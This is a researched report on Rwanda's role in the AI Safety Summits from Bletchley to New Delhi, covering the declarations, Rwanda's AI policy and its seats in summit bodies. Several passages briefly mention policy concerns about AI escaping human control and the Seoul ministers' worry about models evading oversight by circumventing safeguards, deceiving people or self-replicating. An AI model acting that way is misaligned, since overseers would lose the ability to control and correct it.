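# Rwanda at the International AI Safety Summits

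## The AI summits and Rwanda's invitation

Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African states at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi to discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence, and Rwanda has endorsed a text at each of those meetings. No company in Rwanda builds the kind of AI models that prompted the first summit, so the most likely reasons for the country's inclusion are its early national AI policy and Britain's wish for guests from outside the rich world.

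*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the text agreed by the participants, ends with a list of 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its list of confirmed attendees, includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights among the academic and civil society guests.

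### The summit series

Each host has chosen its own name and theme.

| Summit | Place and dates | Text Rwanda endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Paris Statement |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration |
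| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Still to come |

The New Delhi dates are those India had announced when The Week published *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), a few weeks before the New Delhi summit. At Seoul, Rwanda joined the ministers' statement but not the separate leaders' declaration.

The summits' subject has broadened as their names have changed. The UK confined its meeting to the most advanced models and their possible dangers. France chose "action" over "safety" for its summit's name, and the Paris Statement is about inclusive and sustainable AI. India chose "impact", and Switzerland calls its meeting simply an AI summit. The Swiss government confirmed the next summit in the Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity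 and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety, which was the whole programme in 2023, is now only part of the second priority. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo, a Swiss news service.

### Frontier AI and the case for a new forum

The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI, which the Bletchley Declaration described as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. The declaration also covered some narrow systems, built for one kind of task, whose capabilities could cause harm. A model trained on biological sequences would be an example.

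The declaration gives two main reasons for concern. Nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict, and many of the risks cross borders. It singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and warns that the models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. The UK Government, which hosted the summit, had argued similarly in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that a system's design, training data and uses interact in ways that are nearly impossible to predict, and that the technology was moving too fast to delay discussion.

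Governments already had places to talk about AI, which Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. The G7 group of large rich democracies had its Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy economies, had its AI Principles. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was another intergovernmental body. Frank reports that British officials justified a further meeting by arguing that these either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI governance or drew on advanced economies. The UK wanted a meeting on a narrower subject with a wider range of countries.

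Frank sorts the talks into four kinds of risk: misuse, mainly by non-state groups; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI" that escapes human control; and the effects of AI spreading through society, such as bias and lost jobs. The last caused the most argument. Many civil society groups thought that focusing on frontier models would draw attention away from harms people were already suffering. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, made a milder version of this complaint. Hall and Ray welcomed the declaration but thought the turn towards catastrophic risk, partly under the influence of US technology companies, made it harder to deal with nearer problems such as election disinformation.

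That complaint has some merit for a country like Rwanda, which is mostly a buyer and user of AI. But the cross-border argument also applies to Rwanda, because a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can reach a country that has no AI developer. Outside the summits, such a country has few chances to question the governments and companies that develop AI.

### Who speaks for Rwanda

The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) leads Rwanda's AI policy. Its *About The Ministry* page describes its mission as economic growth and poverty reduction through technology policy, so the ministry approaches AI mainly as a development question. Its minister, Paula Ingabire, attended the Bletchley summit. The African technology news site Condia illustrates its article *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* with a summit photograph that shows her alongside Bosun Tijani,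 Nigeria's minister for the digital economy.

Ingabire took over the ministry on 22 October 2018 (MINICT, *Minister Paula Ingabire takes over as the Minister of ICT and Innovation*, 2018), five years before the summits began. She had previously run the ICT business department of the Rwanda Development Board and coordinated both the Kigali Innovation City project and Smart Africa, an initiative to use broadband for economic growth across the continent. She trained in computer engineering and then in system design and management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her career has focused on infrastructure and investment, which the national AI policy also emphasizes.

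The Kigali daily *The New Times* called the minister Paula Musoni on 3 December 2026, in a report on talks with the Chinese company Alibaba that allAfrica republished as *Rwanda, Chinese Tech Giant Explore Deeper Cooperation* (2026). The first name and the office are the same, so this is almost certainly Paula Ingabire with a newer surname. The ministry's own page used Ingabire in June 2026, and that is the name to look for in accounts of the summits up to New Delhi.

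MINICT does much of its AI work with the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, or C4IR Rwanda. The United Nations Development Programme's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) says the centre was the first African member of a World Economic Forum network and that it designs and tests policy on AI, data and other new technologies. On its website, in *Artificial Intelligence Background*, MINICT says C4IR Rwanda contributed to the national AI policy and the country's data protection law. The page also says the centre piloted rules for medical chatbots with the health company Babylon. The centre therefore acts more as a drafter of policy for the ministry than as an outside critic.

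### The National AI Policy of 2023

Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy on 20 April 2023, about six months before the Bletchley summit. Condia counted Rwanda among the few African countries with such a policy. The consultancy Access Partnership, in *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, called the policy the first of its kind in Africa, but Egypt had published a national AI strategy in 2021.

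MINICT wrote the policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), with help from C4IR Rwanda; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; and FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The drafters held eight workshops and consulted more than 120 people. *The National AI Policy* (2023), the summary that MINICT published, lists their aims as using AI for economic growth and a better quality of life, and making Rwanda "a global innovator for responsible and inclusive AI". The drafters also wanted the country to serve as "Africa's AI Lab", where companies and researchers from elsewhere come to experiment.

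The policy has six priority areas. Skills, computing infrastructure and data are the "enablers". Adoption in government and adoption in business are the "accelerators". The sixth area, ethical guidelines, is the only "safeguard". Fourteen recommendations follow, and then an implementation plan with activities numbered up to 73. By that numbering the plan divides like this:

| Priority area | Activities |
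|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | 21 |
| Infrastructure and computing | 18 |
| Private-sector adoption | 12 |
| Public-sector adoption | 8 |
| Data | 7 |
| Ethical guidelines | 7 |

Skills rank first in the plan by any count. It provides for an apprenticeship scheme, funding for master's and doctoral students, AI modules in school subjects, teacher training and a special visa for exceptional talent. In allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues that the government deliberately put skills first because it wanted people who could understand AI before it wrote rules to govern it. This is plausible, and Mugisha says Ingabire has described the emphasis on skills as intentional. His claim that skills make up roughly 70 per cent of the policy's substantive content is harder to accept. They account for 21 of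 the 73 activities, or 29 per cent, and four of the fourteen recommendations. A few activities under other headings also involve training, but far too few to bring the share near 70 per cent.

Condia reported that Rwanda had set aside about $76.5 million for the policy over five years. MINICT's summary refers to a budget for each policy area but gives no total, so the figure depends on Condia's report alone.

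The summary refers to RURA's separate guidelines on the ethical development and implementation of AI but does not set out what they require. Mugisha names five principles behind the policy: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. Mugisha considers explicability the hardest to meet because it requires regulators to understand how an AI system works. These are policy commitments, so a company that ignores them breaks no AI law. Under the plan, RURA is to revise the guidelines every three years and run "sandbox" projects, in which developers test new systems under controlled conditions. Officials in each ministry are to take on AI ethics as part of their duties.

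The policy's summary does not mention frontier AI or catastrophic risks, such as models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. MINICT writes there that AI's opportunities are "inextricably connected with risks", but the remedies it proposes are guidelines, trained regulators and better procurement. The omission is understandable in a plan to get AI into Rwandan clinics, banks and farms, and the cabinet approved the policy before the UK had made frontier risk a subject for a summit. Still, when Ingabire travelled to Bletchley, Rwanda's AI policy addressed different problems from those on the agenda. The later summits, with their talk of inclusion and impact, have come closer to Rwanda's own priorities. The cabinet has since gone further than the policy and approved a National AI Agency, as KT Press' *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (2026)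 reported in June.

### Why the UK invited Rwanda

The British government explained its guest list only in general terms, without singling out Rwanda. In its introduction to the summit, it said it wanted a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society groups that had "already done thinking in this area". Formal talks with other governments began in early September 2023, about two months before the summit. Before the event, a minister said that the meeting had to be "small but international", with around 100 participants, and that the UK had considered its own national security in choosing them (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). About 150 representatives attended, according to the chair's statement (UK Government, 2023).

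Geography also mattered. In its press release on the declaration, the UK Government (2023) emphasised that the 28 countries came from across the globe, including Africa. CSIS describes a group drawn from every region and income level, and lists nine participants that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and GPAI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. If the UK wanted to include countries outside these groups, it had good reason to invite some African governments, but this does not explain why it invited Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in particular.

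Everything beyond this point is inference. Rwanda may have been invited because it had an AI policy, which would fit the British remark about prior thinking. But Adoni Conrad Quenum pointed out in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities* (We Are Tech Africa, 2023) that neither Nigeria nor Kenya had a national AI strategy, and the UK invited both. Egypt had one and does not appear among the countries at Bletchley. A strategy was therefore neither necessary for an African government to be invited nor enough by itself.

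The policy may still have counted in Rwanda's favour. A host looking for African voices would think early of Nigeria and Kenya, which are much larger, so Rwanda needed some other claim to attention. Condia mentions two more points in its favour from the same year: Kigali had hosted ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, on its first visit to Africa, and the AI company InstaDeep had picked Rwanda for its African research hub. Condia also reports that all three invitees ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI. The best guess is that the UK wanted a handful of African governments and that Rwanda was easy to add because it had a finished policy and regularly hosted conferences.

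Inviting governments did less for people in the continent's AI community who worked outside government. Hall and Ray thought it remarkable that low- and middle-income countries took part at all, but they rated the Global South's non-government presence as "middling at best" and called the process before the summit opaque. Non-government participants learned they had places a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. European and American research institutions made up much of the participant list.

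Rwanda had been seeking seats in international AI forums. The last of the National AI Policy's fourteen recommendations is to help shape AI principles in such forums, and the final activity in the plan is for RURA to apply to join bodies such as GPAI and the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. One measure of success is the number of platforms in which Rwanda is an official member. Within months, Britain invited Rwanda to a forum that the policy had not named.

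## What Rwanda agreed to in the summit declarations

Rwanda has endorsed four summit texts, none of which is a treaty. A treaty binds a state under international law, usually once its parliament or head of state has ratified it. The summit texts are not ratified, and no court or penalty enforces them. The clearest evidence of their status is in European Union records, because member states vote on what the EU endorses. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) lists the Bletchley text under "Approval of non-binding instruments". The Council's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) uses the same label for the Seoul texts, and its *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shortens the label to "NBI" for the Paris Statement. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also describes that declaration as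 nonbinding.

Officials say that countries "signed" these texts, but they use the word loosely. The UK Government's published copy of the Bletchley Declaration ends with a list headed "The countries represented were" and has no signature block. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) has the countries "agreeing to" the declaration, while HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, from a minister to a fellow parliamentarian, has them signing it. Canada's copy of the Paris Statement lists "signatory countries", and India's copy of the New Delhi Declaration lists "endorsing" ones. In each case, a government lets the host print its name under an agreed text. For Rwanda, "signed" means that the government publicly accepted the wording, but nobody can sue it for failing to act on it.

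### Bletchley: the danger and who must deal with it

The governments at Bletchley went further in describing catastrophic danger than those in Paris or New Delhi. They said frontier AI could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means that a system pursues what people want it to pursue. Loss of control happens when it does not and people cannot easily correct it.

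The declaration says that companies building unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they are to meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments also encouraged these companies to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. This suits a country with no such company, but it also leaves that country relying on work it cannot inspect.

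Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on those risks, including tools for safety testing and the public-sector expertise to use them. They added that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", which leaves a small government free to do very little. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The first practical result was what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rwanda has a nominee on the report's Expert Advisory Panel.

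The promise to developing countries is even weaker. The governments "welcome" policies that could help such countries build AI capacity, but name no donor, sum or date. The money came in a separate announcement. According to the chair's summary, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners put together an £80 million programme to work with innovators and institutions across Africa. The UK government's summary also describes Rwanda's situation better than the declaration does. It reports participants' point that developing countries may lack the technology to design AI but "will still be significantly impacted by its deployment and use".

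### Seoul: why Rwanda is in one text and not the other

The Seoul summit produced two political texts. Leaders agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) prints both in full. Rwanda is listed only in the Ministerial Statement because of who was invited to each meeting.

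The leaders met online in a small group. The Public's Radio's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit* reported that South Korea's presidential office had invited the G7, Australia, Singapore, the UN, the EU and a handful of companies. No African state was on that list. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official programme, says the hosts would ask "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were carrying out their Bletchley commitments. The ministers' session the next day was for the 30 countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, including Rwanda.

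Countries did not strictly have to attend the Seoul leaders' session to join its declaration. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, notes that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". The hosts could therefore have offered the declaration to more countries, but there is no sign that they offered it to Rwanda or that Rwanda turned it down. Some accounts leave out the second text. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, for example, gives Seoul eleven signatories, which is the count for the leaders' declaration alone.

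The leaders went further than the ministers on institutions. In their declaration, they supported AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex, they said they aimed to build an international network for safety science. Possible steps included sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and designing tests together. The ministers mentioned partnerships between institutes but not a network.

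On risk, the ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They named two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous:

- The model could give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could evade human oversight, by getting round its safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission.

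The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

They also agreed that safety testing has to consider "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". This matters for Rwanda because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Kinyarwanda, and a tester who works only in English would not find out. The ministers also committed to AI education and capacity-building and saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries, but they again attached no budget.

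### A worked example: paragraph 1.2

Paragraph 1.2 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement shows how much of this applies to a country that uses frontier models but does not build them. For example, a hospital in Kigali might buy software that runs on an American company's frontier model and helps nurses decide which patients to see first.

The ministers begin by recognising their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models. The sentence covers the "design, development, deployment and use" of models that are "commercially or publicly available". The American model is on sale in Rwanda and the hospital uses it there, so this role falls to Rwanda regardless of where the developer is based. Rwanda would meet the expectation by, for example, requiring a clinician to review the software's advice and the hospital to report serious errors. The sentence does not cover a model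 that its developer keeps in-house, even if the model's effects could reach Rwanda.

In the next, narrower sentence, the ministers recognise an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside evaluations, but only for models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. For the American model behind the hospital's software, that role belongs to the United States, and Rwanda depends on the Americans to perform it well. If the software ran on a Chinese model instead, no government in the statement would have that role, because China is not among the countries listed. This gap matters in practice because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release powerful models for free.

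The ministers also acknowledge a role in identifying the thresholds, in partnership with companies, researchers and others. Here they do not distinguish between countries that develop models and countries that use them. Rwanda therefore has the same standing as the United States to argue about where to set the threshold for a model's help with a biological weapon, although it has far less information.

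The paragraph closes with criteria for judging a model's risk, some of which the user can assess better than the developer. The developer knows most about a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the ministers also list foreseeable uses, the setting in which people deploy a model, and the larger system around it. The Kigali hospital knows things the developer probably does not, such as whether a nurse checks the software's advice and how well it works for patients who describe their symptoms in Kinyarwanda.

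| Role in paragraph 1.2 | What triggers it | Does it reach Rwanda? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up frameworks to manage risk | A frontier model is available and in use | Yes, for deployment and use |
| Promote outside evaluations | Someone develops a potentially dangerous model in the country | No |
| Help to identify severe-risk thresholds | Being party to the statement | Yes, as a partner |

Two later paragraphs add to what Rwanda agreed to. In paragraph 1.4, the ministers discuss working with organisations that deploy frontier AI, as well as those that develop it, on safeguards such as human oversight. In paragraph 1.6, they plan to share test data and good practice through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute can use another body.

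These commitments are all weak. To "recognise our role" is weaker than promising to act, and the ministers set no deadline for the frameworks. The ethical guidelines from Rwanda's utilities regulator could serve as a start.

### Paris: access first, and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, and the statement opens in the name of participants from more than 100 countries. The first of its six priorities is making AI accessible in order to reduce digital divides. Safety appears in the second, as one of several adjectives that include "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". A short passage near the end commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risk that it promises to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", which covers disinformation and similar problems. The statement does not include severe-risk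 thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had hoped to have in draft by then. CSIS overstated the change only slightly when it wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

Developing countries got more attention. The participants stressed the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping these countries build AI capacity, recognised the African Union's continental AI strategy, and listed the Kigali summit among the next milestones. The main concrete offer was a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", to support shared data, models, computing power and training. The French presidency's press version, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), names nine founding members of the platform in a footnote, including Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco but not Rwanda. Endorsing the statement did not commit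 a country to the platform. Italy told the EU Council that it would decide later whether to join because it had too few details.

The statement calls for little from governments beyond continued dialogue and cooperation, including UN talks on AI governance. In the same press version, the statement covers only civil uses of AI.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration. The US government gave no formal reasons, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Hallam 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). CSIS reports that the Americans also disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

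Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. A British minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the UK agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The Law Gazette summed up the objection as a feeling that the statement was "too wishy-washy". The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington, with a spokesman saying "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. The UK did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, which makes the denial easier to believe.

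Rwanda signed the statement, but the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, and the United Kingdom, which started the summits, did not. Rwanda's government had much less reason to hesitate than theirs, since the text made access and capacity-building top priorities and placed no burden on the country.

Rwanda is on both published lists of signatories to the Paris declaration, although the lists differ. The version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's version has Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and adds international organisations, research institutes and a company, Hugging Face. One likely reason for the differences is that the list was still open. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported the Élysée as saying that more countries could sign.

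### New Delhi: everyone back, on easier terms

The declaration is dated 19 February 2026 but was not released until late on 21 February, when 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The text and list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) do not contain the words "frontier", "safety" or "risk". In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, and they support voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. They also recognise a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt.

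That collection could be useful in Kigali, where a regulator has little chance of building its own tests. Other schemes in the text could also be useful there, such as a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, a store of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network linking scientific institutions. Nearly all of them are "voluntary", and the participants mostly "take note" of them, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without promising to join or pay for them. A government could therefore endorse the declaration and do nothing without contradicting it.

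The New Delhi text's voluntary wording probably made American support easier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* highlights the terms "voluntary" and "non-binding" when discussing the US endorsement. The US position had hardly changed since Paris. Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, recalled approvingly in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that Vance had tried to turn the conversation in Paris "from safety to opportunity". TIME quotes Kratsios as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Britain's return is harder to explain by the wording, because its objections in Paris, about governance and national security, apply at least as well to the New Delhi text.

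India announced separate "frontier AI commitments" at the summit. According to TIME, these emphasized sharing data about how people use AI and did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on risk.

### The four texts compared

| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the AU Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
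| Frontier risk | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control | Weapons, evasion of oversight, thresholds | Short passage on trust and safety | General "security aspects" |
| For developing countries | Support for capacity-building | Training, joint research, more diverse tests | Access as first priority; public interest platform | Voluntary schemes for access and shared tools |
| Asked of governments | Risk-based policies, shared research | Frameworks for available models, work on thresholds | Dialogue and cooperation | Almost nothing specific |
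| US and UK | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| African states | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states on all four lists. Nigeria joined the first three but is missing from New Delhi's. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined after the summit, by 24 February. The ministry's list has since grown to 92 entries, still without Nigeria. Nigeria could still join late, as New Zealand did at Bletchley. Counting New Zealand, Rwanda is one of 19 countries in all four texts. The 19 do not include the United States, the United Kingdom or China, the countries with the most influence over the technology.

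### The case for and against texts that bind no one

An obvious criticism of such texts is that they let governments look busy. Some participants at Bletchley already thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Someone also suggested that governments might presume certain models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. The declaration included neither idea. Before the Paris summit closed, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign a statement it considered extremely vague. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because they had produced so little.

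Defenders of the non-binding declarations can point to what followed the first two summits. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* credits Bletchley with the British and American safety institutes and the scientific report. By the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had also announced institutes. Companies made safety commitments at Seoul, and CSIS found that many had complied by the Paris summit. A non-binding text can also bring in governments that would never ratify a treaty on the subject, and it gives them shared terms for the next negotiation.

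This defence works well for 2023 and 2024, though it is hard to know how much the declarations contributed. Governments announced the institutes at the same meetings and might have built them anyway. The defence is much weaker for the later texts, which dropped most of the vocabulary. Rwanda also benefited less directly from this follow-up than richer signatories did, since all the institutes CSIS lists are in rich countries.

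The Seoul Ministerial Statement gave Rwanda wording it can quote. In it, Rwanda, the United States and 25 other countries agreed that developers have a particular responsibility for safety and that governments should talk to them about the risks. No later text withdrew this. If Rwanda's regulator asks an American company how its model behaves in Kinyarwanda, the company can refuse to answer, but the regulator can cite a statement that the US government accepted.

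## Rwanda's seats in summit bodies and its capacity at home

Rwanda has endorsed summit texts, sent people to the summits, put an expert on the panel that reviews the summits' scientific report, and approved a National AI Agency. But it was not a founder of the international network of AI safety institutes, and none of the public descriptions of the new agency mentions testing AI models.

### Who represented Rwanda

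Ingabire went to Bletchley in 2023 and was in New Delhi around the time of the 2026 summit. The evidence shows that Rwanda was involved in the Seoul and Paris summits, but not whom it sent.

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' meeting in Seoul, and Rwanda is the only African one (*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, 2024). Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, also counted 19 countries and included Rwanda. Kenya and Nigeria adopted the ministers' statement without being on the ministry's list, so a government did not have to be listed as a main participant to join the statement. Neither source names Rwanda's delegate. The participants list that the hosts issued with the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) is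 the most likely place to find the name.

Whoever went had unusual access to AI companies. According to the Japanese ministry, those taking part included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One session dealt with AI safety, and another covered energy use, jobs and disinformation.

South Korea's guest list for the leaders' online session the day before included no African state. CSIS wrote that the session brought together the same governments as the Bletchley summit, which would include Rwanda, but the guest list is better evidence.

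No record has been found of who represented Rwanda in Paris. Its signature on the Paris Statement does not prove that a minister attended, because governments could sign after the summit.

The evidence from New Delhi comes from a side meeting. Daily Excelsior's *Rwanda IT Minister calls on Dr Jitendra, discusses next-generation sectors* (2026) includes a photograph of Ingabire with India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, "on the sidelines" of the summit. Her delegation included Jacqueline Mukangira, Rwanda's high commissioner to India, and Esther Kunda, who heads innovation and emerging technologies at MINICT, according to 5 Dariya News' *India–Rwanda Discussions Focus on AI, Bio-Manufacturing and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singh talked about cooperation on AI, biotechnology and nuclear energy. Such meetings may matter as much as the declaration to a government that treats AI as a development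 question.

### The Expert Advisory Panel

Rwanda's most durable seat is on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* explains who sits on the panel, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how they used its advice for the second edition. The process has five steps:

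1. Each country invited to Bletchley may nominate one person, as may the EU, the OECD and the UN.
2. A team of more than 30 people, led by Yoshua Bengio as chair, writes the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts.
3. Panel members review a consolidated draft, as do senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. The panel gives technical feedback only and does not endorse any policy.
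4. The writers and the chair decide which comments to use. They have full discretion over the content, and the chair has ultimate responsibility.
5. After publication, panel members promote the findings in their own countries.

Suppose the writers drafted a claim that a safeguard works well, based only on tests in English. Rwanda's nominee could point out that these tests give little evidence about Kinyarwanda and suggest narrowing the claim. The writers would have to consider the comment but could reject it, since no panel member has a veto. Under the rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024), the writers should acknowledge where experts disagree, and the report can note dissenting views.

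Rwanda's nominee is Crystal Rugege, managing director of C4IR Rwanda. She was on the July 2025 panel list, and Bengio and colleagues still name her among the report's authors in February 2026. Kenya and Nigeria each nominated someone who works for or advises a ministry. Rugege is formally further from government, although her centre drafts policy with MINICT. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, had a nominee on the July 2025 list but is not among the 29 countries in the 2026 report, so unlike Rwanda it no longer appears to be represented on the panel.

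Readers cannot tell what Rugege changed, because the report does not attribute comments to individual reviewers. Two Rwandan organisations also reviewed the 2026 draft: Digital Umuganda, a language technology company, and the Center for Law and Innovation at the Certa Foundation. Bengio and colleagues name both in the acknowledgements but do not describe their comments.

The second edition also contains less about the problems in Rwanda's own AI policy. Bengio's team narrowed it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped topics such as bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. Rwanda has few other sources of expert evidence on frontier risks, so the narrower report may still be more useful to it than another survey of AI ethics.

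### The safety network and the Paris platform

Kenya and Nigeria have taken up some places that Rwanda has not.

| | Rwanda | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main participant in the Seoul ministers' sessions | Yes | No | No |
| Nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founder of the safety institute network | No | Yes | No |
| Founder of the Paris public interest platform | No | Yes | Yes |
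| Named support at the launch of AI for Development | No | Yes | Yes |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024, is the most important of these for safety work. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) lists the founders as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to Kenya News Agency.

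The members set out to work on three technical problems, which were AI-generated content, testing foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and assessing the risks of advanced systems. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that they also agreed on six principles for risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. A government in the network can learn how others test a model and argue for tests in its own languages, which involves it more directly in the work than commenting on a report once a year.

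The network grew out of the Seoul leaders' text, which Rwanda did not join. That alone does not explain Rwanda's absence from the network, because Kenya became a founding member without joining the text. The network also accepted founders with government-mandated offices that help with safety and evaluation, even if those offices were not called AI safety institutes. The Rwandan government has not published a reason for its absence. It may have had no suitable office in 2024 or preferred to put its effort elsewhere.

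Rwanda is not a founder of the Paris platform for public interest AI. This matters less for safety than its absence from the safety network, but it is harder to reconcile with Rwanda's AI policy, because the platform offers the kind of shared resources that Rwanda says it needs.

Rwanda has a more prominent seat outside the summit series. In July 2026, President Paul Kagame became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, a body under the UN's International Telecommunication Union, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026) reported. The other co-chair is Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The commission's 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland. The role gives Kagame a platform among heads of state and executives but does not replace technical work on model testing.

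### What the Bletchley money was for

Britain was to contribute £38 million to AI for Development, the £80 million programme for Africa announced at Bletchley, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). The partners planned to spend the money over five years on university fellowships, local innovators and AI governance, starting in sub-Saharan Africa.

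The UK set itself some measurable goals:

- bring the benefits of AI to 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- create or expand at least eight responsible AI laboratories at African universities
- help at least ten countries create sound rules for AI
- make five or more African countries influential in the worldwide debate on AI

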